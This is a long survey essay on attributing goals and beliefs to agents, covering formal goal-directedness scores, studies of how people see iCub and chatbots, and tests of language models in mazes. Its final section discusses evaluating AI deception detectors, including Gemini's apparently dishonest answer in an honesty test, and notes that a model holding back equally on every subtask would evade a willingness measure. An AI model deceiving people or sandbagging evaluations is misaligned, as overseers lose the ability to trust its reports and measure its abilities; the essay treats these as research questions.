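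The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a system's behaviour is the only best behaviour for some goal and surroundings if and only if it involves no randomness. Exceptions arise when an agent's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. If he always exits, he leaves too early, and if he never exits, he misses both. His best strategy is to toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. An observer who didn't know about his memory would probably see only random driving.

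McGregor and colleagues present their result as a challenge to attempts, like that of Orseau and colleagues, to recognise agents by their behaviour. It shows that optimal behaviour alone can't be a sign of agency. But it is less of a problem for methods that treat complicated goals as less probable. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that an observer can either weight all goals equally or give less weight to goals with longer descriptions. The second option gives very little weight to a goal that lists everything the system does, because its description is as long as the behaviour it is meant to explain. McGregor and colleagues agree that such goals are rarely useful as explanations, and say that their framework can't yet pick out the better interpretations.

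The beliefs we attribute to an agent depend heavily on the goals we attribute to it. Suppose an agent has two attempts, wants to succeed at least once, and can't tell whether its first attempt worked. The first attempt works nine times out of ten. On the second attempt, action A succeeds if the first one worked, and action B succeeds if it failed. A rational agent always chooses B, because B guarantees one success and a second would be no use to it. An observer who thought the agent wanted as many successes as possible would wrongly conclude that it believed its first attempt had probably failed.

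### A score for goal-directedness

Calling something an agent or a device leaves out how strongly it pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this, based on Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals when doing so helps us predict. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

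1. Choose a decision to explain (which way the mouse goes) and a possible goal (getting the cheese).
2. For every level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Pick the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does, which here is 80%.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess from the accuracy of this prediction.

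The researchers measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse did. This is −0.50 for the best prediction and −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. When there are two choices and the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, wherever the cheese is, the whole calculation reduces to:

score = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Apart from the units, this score equals what the best code saves per dot on Dennett's black bars when noise has flipped a share 1 − *p* of the dots. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away from it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could give avoidance a negative score.

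A mouse that always goes left scores 0 if the cheese moves from side to side, because it gets the cheese half the time. If the cheese is always on the left, the same mouse gets the maximum score, although it may be no more than the device in the corridor. The score therefore depends on which circumstances the researcher includes.

The score is provably always 0 for an outcome the system can't affect. In tests on a simulated agent crossing a windy grid beside a cliff, the score fell as the agent's choices became more random, as expected. Enlarging the target from one square to as many as four also lowered the score, because the task became easier and more ways of behaving led to success by accident. But the score stayed high when the calculation searched for the goal that best explained the agent's behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal fitted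 its behaviour better than the one it had been rewarded for reaching.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A researcher has to be able to test different behaviours in the system's surroundings, so recordings aren't enough. If the possible goals include the system's own actions, any system that doesn't act randomly gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that every such system has a trivial interpretation. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Two systems that differ only in their first move can end up in different places and get very different scores. The researchers therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a score of 0, which the forgetful driver would get for tossing his coin, doesn't show that a system has no goal.

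### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

Even if we know that a system is rational and know what it wants, we may be unable to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much we can predict from its past behaviour. They assume that the system always does what it expects to work best, and that it has learned exactly what each of its actions leads to in the circumstances where we have observed it.

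Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, Old and New. During training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. New cures all of them and Old cures half. Among the other 60%, each treatment cures a third. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

The AI could choose either drug, though New seems the obvious answer. Nobody has seen what would happen if the other 60% had good blood pressure, so the AI could believe anything about them. Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs that fit the training data perfectly. In the first, New would cure 80% of the patients who take it and Old only 20%, while in the second, New would cure 40% and Old 80%. An AI with the first set would choose New and an AI with the second would choose Old, even though they behaved identically during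 training.

Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good, New cures everyone and Old cures half, which gives New an advantage of 0.2 when averaged over all patients. The other 60% could raise or lower this by up to 0.6, so the AI may believe that New's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If 90% of patients had had good blood pressure during training, with the same cure rates among them, the range would have been 0.35 to 0.55, and we could have been sure that the AI would choose New.

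Watching the system in more environments narrows the range. But if we know only that the new circumstances will differ in some way, the researchers prove that we can't rule out any action. The same is true if the system may have learned to want something other than what we rewarded and we have no idea how the two are related. Even in familiar circumstances, we can't infer some beliefs from behaviour. For example, any behaviour is compatible with an AI believing that a person would have fared just as well under its decision if they had belonged to a different group, which is one definition of fairness.

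This is a different problem from the one McGregor and colleagues describe. The two medical AIs would behave differently if we gave them patients who take the drug, so a further experiment could tell them apart. But a system's sensible goal and its trivial one may lead to the same behaviour in every possible experiment. Dennett can say there is a fact about what each medical AI believes, because his patterns include what a system would do in other circumstances. If two interpretations predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, he can only prefer the simpler one.

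### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their arguments use variations on the example of the mouse and the cheese.

If there is no cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes the definition too permissive, since every mouse then counts as doing as well as possible. They grant that the score is 0, but reply that 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get there. This is true, but it shows only that observing a mouse where there is no cheese is a poor way to find out whether it wants cheese.

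The example reveals a weakness in a score based only on what the mouse can achieve. A hungry mouse might search the corners where it found cheese yesterday. People can recognise behaviour like this. They worked out that the student wanted food from a truck that wasn't there by considering what he believed, and the 2017 food-truck model also includes his beliefs. So the missing cheese is a good reason to include beliefs in the calculation, but not to think that the mouse's goal depends on who is watching.

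Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. For any description of a goal, one can add a further condition and ask whether the agent wants that too. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, or would any piece do? Does it want to eat the cheese now or save it for later? Would cream cheese be good enough? Similarly, a tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour.

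Experiments can settle many questions about exactly what a mouse wants. We can replace the cheese with cream cheese, or offer some that the mouse can't eat until tomorrow. But no series of experiments could settle every such question, and some may have no answer, such as, presumably, whether a mouse that has never dealt with property wants a legal right to the cheese. Dennett accepts the same about the thermostat, which "wants" something to be higher, but not specifically the temperature of a room. Exactly what a mouse wants can be unclear even when it is clearly after the cheese and not the water.

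Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that want the same cheese. If one goes the wrong way, the other has to decide whether the first has lost the scent or is bluffing, which depends on what the first expects the second to do. The calculations soon become too long to carry out. This is a serious practical limit, because AI systems increasingly deal with people and with one another, but a quantity can be objective even if it is too hard to calculate.

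Looking inside the system may not help either, they argue, because systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But sorting points into groups is hardly pursuing a goal, and failing to read these networks' weights doesn't show that nobody could find goals in a system that acts.

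Their most general argument is that researchers who use Dennett to justify their measurements can't also claim to have discovered a system's real goal. They read Dennett as allowing several interpretations of a system to be equally valid if each predicts well. On that view, a score measures how well a particular model fits the system, not a property that the system has on its own.

This is right about the score, since the mouse gets 0.19 only relative to a choice of goal, a set of circumstances and a random guess for comparison. But a relation can be objective too. Whether a key fits a lock depends on both the key and the lock, and not on what anyone thinks. Dennett likewise says that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not how well it predicts. Once two researchers have agreed on the goal, the circumstances and the comparison, the score no longer depends on their choices.

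Observers may still disagree about which hypotheses to compare. In the grid, for example, the triangle that turned back counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal. Observers had good reason to allow for them, because the description with a change of goal predicted the triangle's path far better than either alternative. Observers who start with different lists of hypotheses can often combine the lists and see which hypothesis predicts best. They can also test the hypotheses by moving the balloons.

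Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and observe features such as persistence than try to define the systems' goals. The simulations would provide the variety of circumstances that the corridor example shows is needed. But researchers would still have to decide what a system was persisting in, which raises the question of granularity again.

Mathematical models have shown that any measure of how goal-directed something is depends on the goal and the alternatives considered. Some attributions still predict behaviour better than others. "Seeks A" predicts what the dot will do after the next swap, while "always moves left" has already failed. The observer's choice matters most when two hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the dot would ever do, as with the rational seeker of A and the perverse seeker of B. Dennett would say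 that there is nothing more to find out about which hypothesis is true, whereas Fodor would want to look inside the dot for something that represents A.

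## Studies of how people see robots and chatbots

Suppose someone says that her robot vacuum cleaner wants to get back to its charger. She may believe that it has a desire, or she may just be using the quickest words for what it is about to do. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that researchers often confuse:

- The reality question: does the robot have a mind?
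- The belief question: do people think it has one?
- The attribution question: which mental states do people ascribe to it?
- The intentional stance question: does ascribing mental states help people predict what it will do?

People can interpret behaviour in terms of mental states without believing that there is a mind behind it. Anyone watching a Donald Duck cartoon can tell that Donald is angry with the chipmunks for stealing his food. Thellman and Ziemke criticise a 2012 imaging study by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues, which changed what people believed about their opponent in a game and concluded that they didn't take the intentional stance towards a robot. Someone who believes that a robot has no intentions may still predict its behaviour by treating it as if it had them, as she would with a chess program.

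Only the last question is about Dennett's intentional stance as a method of prediction, and Thellman and Ziemke found that hardly anyone had studied it. Most researchers have asked people to describe or rate what a robot does.

### Picture stories about iCub

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced the InStance questionnaire. It has 34 stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. Two sentences below the photographs explain iCub's behaviour, one mechanically and the other by a mental state. People move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible. In an example from *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019), iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The mechanical explanation is that it is counting, and the mental one is that it thinks it deserves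 more.

The slider runs from 0 for the mechanical sentence to 100 for the mental one, and starts at 50. The 106 Italian-speaking participants averaged 40.7, and averages for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78.

Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards iCub, because the average score was significantly above 0. That test is very easy to pass, since someone who never touched the slider would have scored 50. In their individual answers, people tended to push the slider towards one end or the other, and for most stories they disagreed about which end. The average therefore shows that people leaned towards the mechanical explanation more often, not that they saw iCub as something between a machine and a mind. Among the 89 people who had no experience of robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it.

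The wording of the sentences also matters. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees read them without the photographs and rated them from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental sentences averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, near the middle of the scale, so the researchers rewrote 15 pairs. Counting is still an odd example of a mechanical process, since people need their minds to count. The researchers also tried the questionnaire with photographs of a person, but participants found it strange, presumably because nobody explains a person's actions by the calibration of motors. Without a human score, it is hard to say whether 41 is high or low.

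Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the stories to 353 French speakers, kept the twelve that worked best together, and tested these on another 135 people. The twelve stories fell into two groups. Those showing iCub with people averaged 51 in the first sample and 49 in the second, while those showing it alone averaged 31 and 28. In the 2019 results, the stories with people in them also average higher, at 50 compared with 35 for the others, although Marchesi and colleagues reported no such difference.

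Spatola and colleagues suggest that interactions are more complicated than solitary actions, so people simplify them by thinking about mental states. The presence of other people may also supply a motive. In one story, either iCub has briefly lost its balance or it is trying to cheat by looking at an opponent's cards. The game gives it a reason to cheat, much as the fighting triangles in Heider and Simmel's film gave the disc a reason to hide.

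The researchers also measured how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it more used the intentional stance slightly more (the correlations were 0.22 and 0.26). The researchers describe this as what they had expected, but they begin by predicting the opposite, because people who enjoy effortful thinking would take the trouble to find a mechanical explanation. That prediction was based on the idea that attributing mental states is a habit that careful thought corrects. The correlations are small, but they are evidence against that idea, at least when people have plenty of time to answer.

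### Watching films with a robot

If people attribute mental states to iCub because of what it does, their scores should change when its behaviour does. Marchesi and others tested this in three experiments in 2022. Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues repeated two of them in Singapore (*Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition*, 2024).

People answered half of the InStance questions, watched three short documentaries beside iCub, and then answered the other half. In two of the original experiments, which differed only in how the researchers divided the questions, iCub behaved like a person. It greeted people, asked their names, made eye contact and reacted to the films with sadness, awe or happiness. In the third, it talked about calibrating itself, made repetitive movements and beeped. The table gives the average scores for the two experiments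 that the researchers repeated.

| Country | iCub's behaviour | Before the films | After the films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Human-like | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| Italy | Machine-like | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Singapore | Human-like | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| Singapore | Machine-like | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Scores rose only after iCub had behaved like a person. Its behaviour explained about 7% of the variation in how much people's scores changed, which psychologists would usually call a medium effect. The rise was about 0.8 of a standard deviation in Italy and 0.3 in Singapore, but the difference between the countries wasn't statistically significant. In Singapore, 52 people saw the human-like robot and 40 saw the machine-like one.

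The two versions of iCub differed in so many ways that we can't tell whether the greeting, the eye contact or the reactions to the films mattered most. A hidden experimenter also produced the greeting by playing sentences that an actor had recorded, so anyone who thought iCub meant to be friendly had noticed a real intention but attributed it to the robot instead of a person. We would make the same mistake about Dennett's puppets if we didn't know that Martians were controlling them.

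Someone using Bayes' rule might respond as these people did. A well-timed gasp is more probable if iCub is following the film than if it isn't, so it raises the probability that iCub understands what is happening. Most people expect a robot to beep, so beeps change that probability very little. But the scores would look the same if people had simply come to like a robot that asked their names. Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues (2022), in *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub*, found that scores rose after people and iCub had each done a different part of a target tracking and detection task, so working towards a common goal may be enough to raise them.

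### The same acts by a person and a robot

In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) compared a robot with a human, which InStance does not do. They showed 90 students pictures of eight events in a kitchen, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" and "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a woman in the pictures shown to 47 of the students and a humanoid robot in those shown to the other 43. The students rated each act on scales from 1 to 7.

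Participants judged the woman and the robot equally intentional overall (average ratings of 4.14 and 4.16). They thought the woman had slightly more control over her actions (4.61 against 4.08, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also rated seven kinds of explanation for each act, such as a conscious goal or a personality trait. About four-fifths of these ratings didn't differ significantly between the woman and the robot. The rest differed by roughly half to two-thirds of a standard deviation, and most concerned goals or personality.

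The students thought the woman's good acts were more intentional than the robot's. The paper is inconsistent about which of them scored higher for bad acts, but its averages imply that the robot did, at about 3.3 against 2.9. The students also found it more plausible that the robot had a conscious goal in burning the cake than that the woman did, though they didn't find it very plausible for either. People burn cakes by accident, whereas a robot does what somebody built it to do, so some students may have been thinking of the engineers' intentions rather than the robot's.

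The captions make it hard to see the robot any other way. One reads "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", which already implies an intention to deceive. People may avoid such words when they have a choice. Thellman and Ziemke describe experiments by Brian Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it had "identified the location". Most preferred descriptions that didn't mention mental states.

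### Measuring the brain

Brain measurements avoid some problems with questionnaires, because people don't have to choose a description. In several experiments reviewed by Schellen and Wykowska, people played economic games believing their opponent was either a person or a computer. When they thought it was a person, they showed more activity in brain regions associated with social cognition, cooperated more readily, and were more willing to punish a bad offer by rejecting it. In a similar experiment, Ceylan Özdem and colleagues showed people a robotic avatar. Regions associated with thinking about minds were more active when people believed a person, rather than a program, was controlling it.

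These experiments show that people process the same behaviour differently depending on what they believe is producing it, but not that they stop attributing goals when they believe it is a computer. You may turn down an insulting offer from a person out of resentment, which you would be less likely to feel towards a program. In that case you have withheld Strawson's participant attitude from the program, but not necessarily the intentional stance. Schellen and Wykowska write that believing one's partner is human implies adopting the intentional stance. Even if that is true, people who believe their partner is a computer may adopt it too.

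Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, studied how people understand sarcastic remarks. In one dialogue, someone says "I ate fried chicken all day today" and gets the reply "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 people that the reply came from another person and 29 that it came from an AI companion, and recorded electrical activity at the scalp as they read it. Afterwards, people said whether replies that didn't fit were ironic, polite, due to a misunderstanding, or something else.

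People called the replies ironic significantly less often when they thought an AI had written them, and two of the brain's electrical responses to irony were weaker. The first comes about 200 milliseconds after the key word and reflects early processing of its meaning. The second begins at about 500 milliseconds, and the researchers link it to the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended. They conclude that people take only a "partial" intentional stance towards AI.

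But anyone who says that the AI misunderstood is also attributing a mental state to it, a false belief about what the other speaker meant. An observer who fully accepted that the AI had beliefs and goals might still think it more likely than a person to miss the point and less likely to be sarcastic. The results could therefore reflect what people think AI is good at, and they don't show that people are reluctant to attribute any intentions to it.

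Researchers have also looked for signs of attribution in how people perceive time. When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they tend to judge that the key press happened slightly later than it did. Psychologists use this shift to measure the sense of agency. In *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) found a shift of about 15 milliseconds in 31 people, and it was similar whether the person or the robot iCub pressed the key. People who said on a questionnaire that they were more inclined to attribute intentions to machines placed iCub's key press later, but only when a tone followed. Roselli and colleagues suggest using the shift as an implicit measure of attributed intention. The evidence comes from only 30 people, and the shift may mean only that they thought the key press caused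 the tone.

### Minds attributed to chatbots

Chatbots provide few of the cues that iCub does, but they can talk about themselves. Many studies examine whether people think chatbots are conscious, not whether people credit them with goals. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a review that also covers AI, describes a survey in which most American participants attributed at least some consciousness to language models. It also reports that people more familiar with AI attributed more. This counts against the view that such attributions come from inexperience, though people who already see a mind in chatbots may also use them more.

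People's judgements about whether a chatbot is conscious seem to depend more on what it says about itself than on how much it knows. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that people were most influenced by signs that a language model was reflecting on its own thinking, and by expressions of emotion. Some cues made certain people more likely to think that the model was conscious and other people less likely. If people reached these judgements by inference, they must have started from different assumptions about what a conscious machine would say. For example, one person might take the remark "I might be wrong" as a sign of self-awareness, while another might see it as something a company would train its product to write.

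People also distinguish between a chatbot's intelligence and its feelings. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separated attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. *The Embodied Hijack* reports that the two were related to trust in a model's advice in different ways. A single score for how much mind people see in a chatbot would hide this difference.

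It is less clear how literally people mean these attributions. The same article cites a systematic review which found that people regularly attribute beliefs and goals to artificial systems while admitting these systems have none, especially if the systems use language and respond to what people do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* accepts that some of this is play, but argues that many users may "really mean it", given how some people have acted after becoming closely attached to a chatbot.

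Only a few studies have followed people over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed people who already had an AI companion as they also talked to a new chatbot for several weeks. At first they tended to see the chatbot much as they saw their own companion. By the second week, their ratings of the two differed significantly more on 16 of 22 measures. This suggests that people start from what they know about similar systems and then adjust to the particular one, as an inference-based account would predict, though not all the measures concerned the chatbot's mind. Researchers describe plans in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for what they call the first test of how repeated encounters with AI change the mental states people attribute to it.

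*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) describes conversations in which a language model plays the user, which lets the researchers choose the user's characteristics. The simulated users began to attribute a mind to the assistant early in the conversation. The assistant's style made no difference to this, and giving the assistant a memory increased attribution for only two of the models that played users. The amount of attribution also depended heavily on which model played the user, so the results are hard to apply to people, because we don't know which model, if any, people resemble.

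### Agency, experience and moral standing

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which people compared the minds of characters including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, which the researchers called "agency" and "experience". Agency covered abilities such as memory, planning and thought, while experience covered states such as fear, pain and pleasure. People rated the robot as having some agency but almost no experience.

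People were more inclined to blame characters they thought had more agency, and to give moral rights to those they thought had more experience. If this is right, people could blame a robot for what it does while seeing it as having no claim to protection.

In *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, Theriault and Young (2014) use the distinction to argue that Dennett's intentional stance can't explain moral concern. We can predict what something will do by treating it as having goals, without caring what happens to it. To explain why we care, they add Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack's idea of a "phenomenological stance", in which we attribute emotional experience.

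Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery have questioned both parts of this picture. In 2010, they found that people would say a robot could see red or smell a banana, but not that it could feel pain or anger. They concluded that people deny robots only states that feel good or bad, rather than experience in general. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan then found that people's answers also depend on what the robot is for. In later work, Sytsma and Machery found that agency and experience both matter when people judge whether something has moral rights. So someone who became convinced that a robot had complex plans of its own might think it wrong to destroy the robot, even without believing it could suffer.

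These findings bear on the view that moral standing comes from relationships. Gray and her colleagues found a correlation, so the causation could run in either direction. People may protect the dog because they think it feels pain, or they may be more willing to believe it feels pain because they already love dogs. An experimenter could test this by having people care for a robot for some weeks, without telling them anything new about how it works, and then asking them whether it can suffer.

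### What people mean when they say that a robot wants something

The owner of the vacuum cleaner could mean several things when she says it wants to get back to its charger. She may think it literally has a desire, or that it has only a program and "wants" is a loose name for part of what the program does. She may be playing, as she would with a cartoon character. Or she may find the word convenient for predicting where the machine will go, and have no opinion about whether it has desires.

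These may not all be cases of attributing a desire. In ordinary speech, to attribute a desire to someone is to believe that they have it. A person who treats something as true for convenience is more like someone who accepts a premise for the sake of argument without believing it. If attribution requires belief, the claim that people attribute mental states to robots without believing that robots have them is close to a contradiction. One can avoid this by also counting how people talk about robots and treat them as attribution, but then a high InStance score may reflect only how people talk.

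This also affects comparisons between people and robots. The students who saw the two versions of Ellis gave similar ratings, but may have meant different things by them. They may have meant literally that the woman was happy in the kitchen, but called the robot happy only as they would a character in a story. Researchers could find out by asking people what they meant, or what new information about the robot would make them withdraw the description.

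Thellman and Ziemke would answer that believing a robot's mental states are real doesn't affect how well people predict it, since they know of no evidence that it does. They may be right, but few researchers have looked. The belief does affect how people behave, as the economic games show.

These tests also leave out the first step of Dennett's strategy, which is to treat the system as rational. Someone who says that iCub "was trying to cheat" mentions a goal, but may not expect iCub to choose a sensible way to achieve it. Another person can beat a chess program by assuming that it will find the best move, while insisting that it is only a machine following instructions. InStance would give the first person a high score and the second a low one, even though the second is using Dennett's method. The experiments in which infants watched a ball jump over a barrier are closer to a test of the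 intentional stance in this respect, because they measured whether infants expected the ball to act efficiently.

### Whether these studies can tell an attitude from an inference

Both families of accounts can explain where someone placed the slider. On an inference-based account, people weighed the evidence in the photographs, whereas on an attitude-based account, they were already disposed to see iCub in a certain way and chose the sentence that suited it. The experiments with films come closer to separating the two because they changed the evidence, but they also changed iCub's friendliness.

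The best evidence for an attitude comes from people whose responses don't match their stated beliefs. In an experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, which Rao and colleagues describe, people worked with a computer and then evaluated it. They gave it higher marks when the same computer asked for the evaluation than when they answered on a different computer or on paper, as if they were being polite to it. It is hard to believe they had inferred that the computer had feelings. Their politeness looks like a small part of the attitude Strawson had in mind.

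Attributing agency to a robot or chatbot could still be the kind of automatic inference that theory-theorists describe, as hard to correct as the illusion that a stick in water is bent. To tell whether people are making such an inference or adopting an attitude, researchers need to change a premise of the supposed inference and see what else changes.

Thellman and Ziemke propose an experiment that could do this, although they had a different purpose. People would take Wimmer and Perner's false-belief test with a robot in place of Sally. They also imagine a busy street with three robots: one can detect things behind walls, one can't see through glass, and one has senses like ours. If people infer what each robot believes, telling them about its senses should change their predictions to match, and telling them something false about its senses should produce a corresponding mistake. Thellman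 and Ziemke expect people to start from what they themselves can see and then adjust, which would fit simulation theory.

The same experiment could also measure the participant attitude, for example by recording whether people apologise to a robot after bumping into it. If they apologised equally often to all three robots, and kept apologising after learning that their predictions had been wrong, this would be evidence that the apology doesn't depend on what they had inferred about the robot's beliefs.

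## Testing AI systems for goals and beliefs

If you know that a robot can't see through glass, you can work out some of what it believes about a room. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT. Developers train it first to continue an enormous amount of human writing, and then to give the kinds of response they want. But researchers can rerun a model many times from the same point, change one sentence of what it has read, and record its internal activity, which nobody can do with a person.

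### Why language models strain both accounts

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of minds. When a person says she is afraid, her fear usually helps explain why she says it. A model may produce the same words because people in similar situations wrote them, so anyone who infers fear from the words has to rule out an explanation that rarely applies to people. This also weakens the argument from analogy, since a resemblance that comes from imitation is poor evidence of a shared cause.

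Attitude-based accounts again face the problem that there may be no single character to have an attitude towards, because a model will take on the character of a pirate or a therapist if a user asks it to.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want methods that can tell when a model is trying to mislead someone. To check such a method, they need examples of models deceiving people and of models being honest, and they can't sort the examples without knowing what each model believes and wants. They adopt Dennett's test of successful prediction to determine this.

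The test works best when we already know either the agent's desires or its beliefs. We can usually assume that an animal wants food and safety, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure about both, and many combinations of desires and beliefs fit the same reply.

Smith and colleagues discuss an example from a published test of honesty. The prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and that nobody else knows about a recent incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins. The test counts this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction, as a novelist does, rather than lying. When they asked Gemini what job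 the writer of such a prompt was likely to have, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim, whereas telling it to stop role-playing nearly always ended its performance in scenarios like the President's. Obedience to instructions doesn't seem to explain this, because Gemini didn't keep up the role as persistently when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

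In these cases, Dennett's test no longer gives a stable answer. To find out what someone believes, we ask what they would do if things were different. With a model, we can usually change things only by changing the prompt, and the new prompt may change the belief we were trying to measure or lead the model to play a part. Dennett could reply that a model's beliefs last only as long as a conversation. That is consistent, but it does little to help us predict the next conversation.

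Smith and colleagues add that a chatbot's actions are all utterances. If a man says that a bridge is safe but then takes the long way round, we believe his action over his words. When a chatbot contradicts itself about the bridge, we have only two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues therefore think it may be better to study models that do more than produce text.

### Willingness and ability

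A model that fails at a task may not be pursuing the goal, or may be pursuing it badly. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish these cases by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. They tested each model on the parts of a task, then calculated how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared this with its actual performance.

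Suppose a model has to measure some blocks and build the tallest tower it can. Tests of measuring and stacking show that it could manage 100 centimetres on average, and a model that wasn't trying would manage 20. If it builds a tower of 60 centimetres, halfway between the two, it has used half of its ability. If a weaker model could manage only 60 centimetres and builds a tower of that height, it has used all of its ability.

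Everitt and colleagues found that models' goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their performance scores. Most models didn't fully use their abilities, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately.

This answers one objection to judging goals by success, but it assumes that a model tries hard on the separate parts. If the model holds back equally on everything, it will seem less able than it is and fully willing. The method also measures only how well a model pursues a goal it was given. It doesn't test for goals that nobody gave the model, which would show up mainly as mistakes.

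### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model's mistakes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, mazes written as text, with one symbol for each square. The model chose one move at a time and could see the whole maze, including its own position and the goal, so the researchers could work out every shortest route and check whether each move was on one.

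The model made an optimal move 97% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls, but only 67% of its moves were optimal on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A device that always moves left, like the one in the corridor, would have failed these tests.

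The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Only about 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, and it nearly always reached the goal. In a third kind of maze, two routes were equally short and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71% against 76%).

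Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This could mean that it wanted the key, that it believed the key might be useful, or that the letter K diverted it without any such desire or belief. An experimenter could distinguish the first two explanations by telling the model that the key does nothing. This should correct a mistaken belief, but a desire for keys should persist, at least until picking one up would prevent the model from reaching the goal. If the detours continued even then, it would be hard to call them rational.

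### What the probes found

The researchers also looked for a representation of the maze inside the model. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was in each square from this activity.

The best probe was about 70% to 75% accurate. It nearly always marked the true position of the goal, but it also marked neighbouring squares and often missed walls. Its best estimate of the goal's position was within two squares on average, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at decoding the next move rose from 42% to 66%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers suggest that reasoning turns a rough map of the grid into a decision about the next move.

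They then tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its map. On average, 58% of its wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the map the probe decoded. Explaining the mistakes by the model's map resembles the explanation of why the student walked past the Korean food truck.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. A faithful record of the model's beliefs should also predict its moves better than the real maze does, but 87% of the moves were optimal in the real maze and only 82.5% on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they made the probe choose one square for the goal when the model's own representation was blurred. They got better predictions by accepting any move that suited one of several likely goal positions, but this would help with almost any map because it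 counts more moves as right.

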